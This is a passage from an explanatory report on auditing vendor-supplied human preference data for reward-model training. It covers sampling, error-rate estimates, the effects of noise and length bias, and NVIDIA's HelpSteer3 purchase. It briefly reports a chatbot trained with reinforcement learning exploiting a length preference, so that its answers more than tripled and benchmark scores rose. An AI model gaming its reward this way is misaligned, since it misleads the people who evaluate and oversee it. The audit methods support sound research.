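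1. Give a week's notice. Tell raters the date, whether the work may resume and when they will hear more. If a security problem forces an immediate stop, pay them for the week instead. At an average of five hours each, their wages come to $60,000. Mark the records they produce after the notice, since some people may rush or lose interest.
2. Keep a core of 60 raters on three paid hours a week. Choose them at random from everyone who meets the quality standard, because a vendor's favourites may judge differently from the rest. A four-week pause costs $43,200, but the lab gets 720 hours of work for it. The core can test revised guidelines and flag instructions that still don't make sense.
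3. Pay everyone for a 15-minute exit survey, which costs $6,000. Ask which rule they found hardest to apply, what they did when they couldn't decide, and which shortcuts they saw others use. Send the answers straight to the researchers without names, after the vendor has paid all outstanding wages, so that nobody has to fear losing money or a place on the next project.
4. Have the core rate an overlap sample of 400 pairs before the pause, with three ratings per pair. When work resumes, have both the core and the new raters judge the same pairs.

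The core rates the sample twice because the guideline often changes during a pause. Take a lab that revises its rule so that raters give more credit to answers that admit uncertainty. The results might look like this:

| Who rates the 400 pairs | Guideline | Share choosing the answer that admits uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Core, before the pause | Old | 50% |
| Core, after the pause | New | 65% |
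| New raters | New | 58% |

The core's choices suggest that the new rule adds 15 points among people who know the project, and that the new raters are seven points behind them. Without the middle row, the lab would see only an eight-point rise and might conclude that the rule had a modest effect.

The three sets of ratings cost $36,000, or $24,000 if the core does its second set during its retained hours. If one person's choices are modestly correlated, as assumed for the pilot, 60 raters in each group give a margin of error of about 5.5 points on the seven-point gap. The lab could be fairly confident that the groups differ, but would not know precisely by how much. It could then ask people from both groups to explain their choices on the pairs where the groups disagreed most, and retrain the new raters if they had misunderstood the rule.

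## Auditing the delivered data before training on them

When a vendor delivers 100,000 comparisons, it may report that raters passed their gold questions and agreed with one another. Before training on the data, the lab can have its own researchers rejudge a sample and count how often they choose differently. It should do this before anyone reworks the records. In *AI 数据公司凶猛*, a report on the Chinese data market, Huang and Wang (2026) describe labs that buy 100,000 records and vary their form to make 300,000, so one bad record can become three.

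### From a random sample to a decision

The sample has to be random, because a vendor can put its best work where a buyer will look first. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (Z Finance, 2026) describes a Chinese order for 5 million yuan (about $700,000) that passed through layers of subcontractors until the price was 1.5 to 3 yuan an item. Someone labelled the first 5 percent carefully and padded out the rest. If researchers disagreed with 5 percent of the careful labels and 40 percent of the padding, they would find about 5 percent disagreement in the first 400 records but about 38 percent in a random 400.

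Checking only suspicious records finds more mistakes per hour of review, but it doesn't show how common mistakes are in the full dataset. OpenAI checked 138 tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent, according to Huang and Wang. It had chosen tasks that models often failed, so the rate for all 500 tasks could be much lower.

Two researchers then judge each sampled pair independently, using the version of the guidelines the rater had. They shouldn't see the rater's choice or reason, or know which model wrote which answer. At ten minutes per judgement, judging 400 pairs twice takes about 133 hours, or 33 hours each for four people. Huang and Wang report that research teams at Chinese labs sometimes label data while they wait for computing time, and researchers could do this audit then too.

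If a researcher disagrees with the raters on 20 percent of 400 pairs, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400), or 2 percentage points. The margin of error is about 4 points, so the rate for the whole delivery is probably between 16 and 24 percent. With 100 pairs the margin would be 8 points, and cutting it to 2 points would take 1,600 pairs. The margin hardly depends on the size of the delivery, even if it contains a million comparisons.

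A 20 percent disagreement rate between researchers and raters could be good or bad, depending on how often the researchers disagree with each other. In OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, researchers disagreed with raters 23 percent of the time and with each other 27 percent of the time, so the 23 percent was not evidence of poor rating.

A simple model turns the two rates into an estimate of rater error. Suppose each pair has an answer that the researchers would settle on after discussion. A researcher judging alone misses it with probability a, a rater misses it with probability e, and their mistakes are independent. Then:

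disagreement between two researchers = 2a(1 − a)

disagreement between a rater and a researcher = a + (1 − 2a)e

If researchers disagree with each other on 20 percent of pairs, their own error rate, a, is about 11 percent. If they disagree with raters on 27 percent, the raters' error rate, e, is about 20 percent. The other 7 points of disagreement come from the researchers' own mistakes.

The next step is to look for differences by rater, date and guideline version. A sample of 400 is too small to judge individuals. If each rater made 75 comparisons, 1,333 people produced the delivery, and about three quarters of them wouldn't appear in the sample. But the lab can use all 100,000 records to count how often each rater chose the longer answer. If raters choose it 55 percent of the time on average, a typical rater picks it about 41 times out of 75, and one who picked it 70 times deserves a closer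 look. One or two of the 1,333 will pass 54 by chance, so someone should read a flagged rater's work before removing it.

Splitting the 400 pairs across four weeks leaves 100 per week, and the margin of error on the difference between two weeks is about 11 points. So it is worth drawing a separate sample of 400 before and after a guideline change, or after many new raters join. In *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore quotes a former manager on Scale's programme for Google who recalled that Scale once "dumped 800 spammers" into one team. Even an influx like that could look like a slight decline in an average over the whole programme.

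The results then point to one of four decisions:

| What the researchers find | Likely cause | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| They disagree with raters about as often as with each other | Close calls | Accept |
| The extra disagreement comes from a few raters, dates or an old guideline | Careless or outdated labels | Repair by rerating those records |
| The extra disagreement is spread evenly | Random error | Accept, and buy more ratings per pair if the signal is too weak |
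| The extra disagreement occurs mainly when the shorter answer is right | A habit that raters share | Reject the affected pairs and fix the task before rerating them |

The lab should set its acceptance thresholds before it sees the results, ideally in the contract, because a team that has waited two months for data will be tempted to accept poor work. Raters should keep their pay if they correctly followed a guideline that turned out to be wrong.

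### What random error does

Suppose careful raters prefer answer A with probability p, and random mistakes reverse a share e of all labels. A label for A is then either a choice of A that stayed as it was or a choice of B that a mistake reversed:

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If p is 0.9 and e is 0.2, A wins 74 percent of the delivered comparisons. The log-odds, or the gap between the two scores, fall from 2.2 to 1.05. A still scores higher, but by less than half as much. Subtracting 0.5 from both sides shows why the order survives:

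p′ − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

Random error pulls every preference towards 50 percent, but it reverses one only if the error rate e is above 0.5. Raters who choose at random can't raise e that high, because they are right half the time. If they choose at random on 40 percent of pairs, e is 0.2.

More data can make up for this. The number of ratings needed to detect a slight preference grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 2.8 when e is 0.2. The lab's 100,000 labels are then worth roughly 36,000 clean ones. Collecting several ratings per pair also helps, since a majority of three raters would choose A 83 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for a single rater.

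*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports results that fit this prediction. It trained reward models on the open dataset HelpSteer2 before and after replacing labels with random ones. With the original labels, the model scored 84.3 percent on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better answer. It still scored 75.7 percent with half the labels random, and 53.2 percent with all of them random. RewardBench may understate the damage because formatting gives away some of its answers, as NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* notes.

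A lab that knows e can also correct for it during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for direct preference optimization, a method that trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss for the recorded choice − e × loss for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2e)

The effect of the reversed labels cancels out when averaged over many records. At e = 0.5 the formula divides by zero, because the labels contain no information. The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of e. If A wins 74 percent of comparisons and the audit puts e between 0.16 and 0.24, the true preference for A could be from 85 to 96 percent.

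The guide says that e is between 5 and 20 percent in most real data, but other estimates vary far more. Liu and colleagues, who compared expert checks with repeated questions, cite several studies that found rates above 20 percent. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran error-detection software on five open datasets:

| Dataset | Who chose | Share of records flagged |
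|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

Nobody rerated the records, so these figures are not audit results. The software, Cleanlab, flags labels that contradict a trained model's predictions. It may flag a reasonable minority opinion or miss a mistake that the model has also learned to make. SHP comes from online forums, so its high figure is weak evidence of what a vendor would deliver.

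Pan and colleagues also stress that error rates vary by item. If two thirds of the pairs are easy and have 5 percent error, and the other third are hard and have 50 percent, the average is 20 percent. The labels on the hard pairs contain no information, and a correction based on the average can't restore it.

Human choices can contradict the true reward more than half the time. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared the two in two datasets for a simulated robot hand that manipulates a pen. The choices contradicted the reward 55 percent of the time in one dataset and 60 percent in the other. Random choices would contradict the reward about half the time, so people were probably judging by something the reward didn't measure.

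### What a shared habit does

Suppose a share s of raters always picks the longer answer, while the others pick the correct one 90 percent of the time. When the longer answer is wrong, only the other raters can choose correctly, so the probability that the correct answer is chosen is 0.9(1 − s). That drops below 50 percent once s passes 44 percent. When the longer answer is right, the probability rises to 0.9 + 0.1s.

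The last column of the table assumes that the longer answer is the correct one in 80 percent of pairs.

| Raters who always pick the longer answer | Correct choices when the longer answer is right | When it is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 92% | 72% | 88% |
| 44% | 94% | 50% | 86% |
| 60% | 96% | 36% | 84% |

When 60 percent of raters choose by length, 84 percent of choices are still correct, compared with 74 percent in the example of random error. A lab that looked only at overall accuracy would prefer this delivery, even though the wrong answer gets more votes in a fifth of the pairs.

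When raters share a bias, buying more labels makes the lab more certain of the wrong ranking. If half the raters always choose the longer answer and the other half choose the correct one 90 percent of the time, a correct answer that is shorter wins only 45 percent of the time. With 100 ratings, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the lab can't tell which answer raters prefer. With 10,000, it is about 1 point, and the wrong answer clearly wins. Majority votes don't help either, because a majority of three raters would choose the correct answer only 43 percent of the time.

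Researchers can check whether raters favor longer answers by splitting their sample by whether the correct answer is longer or shorter. Only about 80 of the 400 pairs would have a shorter correct answer, which gives a margin of error of 11 points. If the result were 45 percent, the true figure could be anywhere from 34 to 56 percent, so they would have to rerate more pairs or go back to the pilot's tests with planted errors.

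Automatic cleaning could strengthen a bias that most raters share. Pan and colleagues propose a training method that leaves out records whose labels contradict those of similar records. It beat the alternatives on their benchmarks and should work well against scattered mistakes. But if most raters favor longer answers, it could also leave out records in which a rater correctly chose the shorter one.

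### HelpSteer3-Preference, a purchase on the record

NVIDIA has published an unusually full account of preference data it bought. *HelpSteer3-Preference* contains 40,476 pairs of answers from 17 language models. Raters from Scale AI judged the English items, and raters from the vendor Translated judged the rest, in 13 other languages. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Each pair received three to five ratings, so the released pairs include only about 19 to 32 ratings per person on average, too few to judge most raters individually.

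NVIDIA also published the guideline and the raters' locations. Americans made up 57 percent of the raters on general items but 25 percent on coding, where India accounted for 20 percent and Egypt for 15 percent. A buyer with this breakdown can at least check whether an odd pattern in the coding data comes from one country.

Raters compared two answers on a six-step scale, from one being much better to the other being much better. NVIDIA kept only the three most similar ratings for each pair and dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. The remaining ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

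The researchers credit strict recruitment, quality control and this filtering for the high figure. A buyer can't tell from the 0.89 how much the filtering contributed. If five people choose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three will always match, so keeping the three most similar choices would produce perfect agreement from random choices. The effect is weaker with a six-step scale and sometimes fewer than five raters, but a buyer should still ask for the agreement before filtering and the number of pairs removed.

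Raters were allowed to check facts with a search engine but not to use a chatbot. NVIDIA writes that both vendors took several measures to enforce this but doesn't describe them. A researcher couldn't detect a breach from how often they agreed with the labels. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), an AI judge matched people's recorded choices 68 percent of the time, so disagreement with a third of the labels could mean that either careless people or a chatbot had produced them.

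Under the guideline, raters were supposed to put overall helpfulness first and correctness second, and to lean towards the shorter answer if two seemed tied. This was meant to limit the influence of length, but the preferred answers were still 9 percent longer than the rejected ones on general items, 11 percent longer on science and 19 percent longer on coding. On Translated's items the difference was only 4 percent. As with the lawyers' memos, some of the extra length may have been useful, and the coding instructions called for well-commented code.

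Training greatly magnified the difference. NVIDIA trained one reward model on Scale's English ratings and another on Translated's multilingual ratings, then used each to train a chatbot. On the MT Bench benchmark, answers grew from about 1,800 characters to 6,900 with the English reward model and stayed at about 1,800 with the multilingual one. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning exploited a preference for length in the English data. They also suggest that the extra explanation may suit beginners, who can skip what they don't need.

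Tests of the reward models showed the same difference. The English model picked the right answer 84.6 percent of the time when both answers were concise, but only 59.8 percent when the wrong answer was wordier. The multilingual model fell only from 84.7 to 78.3 percent. Agreement between raters had not revealed this difference. Agreement was highest on the coding items, which had the largest difference in length, and lowest on the multilingual ones.

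As part of its audit, a lab can train a trial reward model on the data and test the model on pairs in which the wrong answer is longer. Training NVIDIA's English model took the equivalent of 24 hours on a machine with eight H100 chips, which would cost less than $600 at $3 per chip-hour.

### Labs' verdicts on their vendors

Labs seldom publish what they think of a vendor's data. In August 2025, two months after Meta bought its stake in Scale, TechCrunch reported that researchers in Meta's new superintelligence group considered Scale's data low quality and preferred to work with Surge and Mercor. A Meta spokesperson disputed that the data had quality problems. The report relied on unnamed sources and gave no error rates, so it shows that some researchers were dissatisfied but not how good the data were.

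OpenAI said it left Scale because it needed more specialised expertise, a reason that concerned what Scale could offer more than how accurate its raters were. Google's view is less clear, but it still set aside $200 million for Scale in 2025, after the programme that Inc. investigated, so the data it received evidently wasn't bad enough to end the relationship.

Chinese labs have become stricter, according to both Z Finance and Huang and Wang. They now run ablations, training a model with and without one vendor's data and comparing the results. They blacklist vendors whose data are messy or don't help, and Z Finance writes that the exclusion is permanent.

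An ablation measures something a lab cares about, but it can favor the wrong data. Liu and colleagues warn that a model's performance is a delayed and noisy measure of any one rater's work. The result also depends on the benchmark. In NVIDIA's project, the English reward model raised the chatbot's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark with an AI judge, from 62.4 to 87.0, while the answers more than tripled in length. The multilingual reward model raised the score to only 69.8 and left the length almost unchanged. A lab that went by this benchmark alone would have ordered more of the English data. Some of the improvement may well be real, but a lab can't tell from the score how much came from length.

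### What an audit cannot recover

Rerating can correct the records a lab has, but it can't restore information nobody recorded or someone threw away. Suppose 36 of 100 raters prefer A, 24 prefer B and 40 see no difference. If the lab discards the ties, A wins 60 percent of the time and leads by 0.41 in log-odds. If it counts each tie as half a vote for each answer, A wins 56 percent and leads by 0.24.

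Discarding ties is common. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* removed ties and longer conversations from two public collections of votes and kept 155,577 votes. NVIDIA didn't offer raters a tie option. It excluded pairs whose average rating favored neither response from its own reward-model training but released them, so other researchers can still use them. If a vendor forces raters to choose and delivers only the winner, the buyer can't tell a tie from a slight preference.

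An audit also can't recover information that nobody asked the raters for. A comparison doesn't record whether the rater believed the answer or would have acted on it. Whole subjects may be missing too. NVIDIA told raters in its guideline to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so rerating every pair in that dataset wouldn't show how its raters would judge an answer about drug doses.

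Mistakes that researchers and raters both make are the hardest to find. Suppose 60 percent of raters believe an invented statistic in a response, and researchers believe it just as often. When a rater and a researcher both choose the wrong answer, the audit counts it as agreement. The estimate of e comes out too low because it assumes their mistakes are independent, and having the same team rerate more pairs won't fix it.

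The lab can send 50 of the 400 pairs to outside specialists, give them the sources and allow an hour for each pair. If the specialists are paid $100 an hour and the vendor's charge doubles that, the audit costs $10,000. The 50 should be a random selection that includes pairs on which raters and researchers agreed, because the researchers would never think to recheck those.
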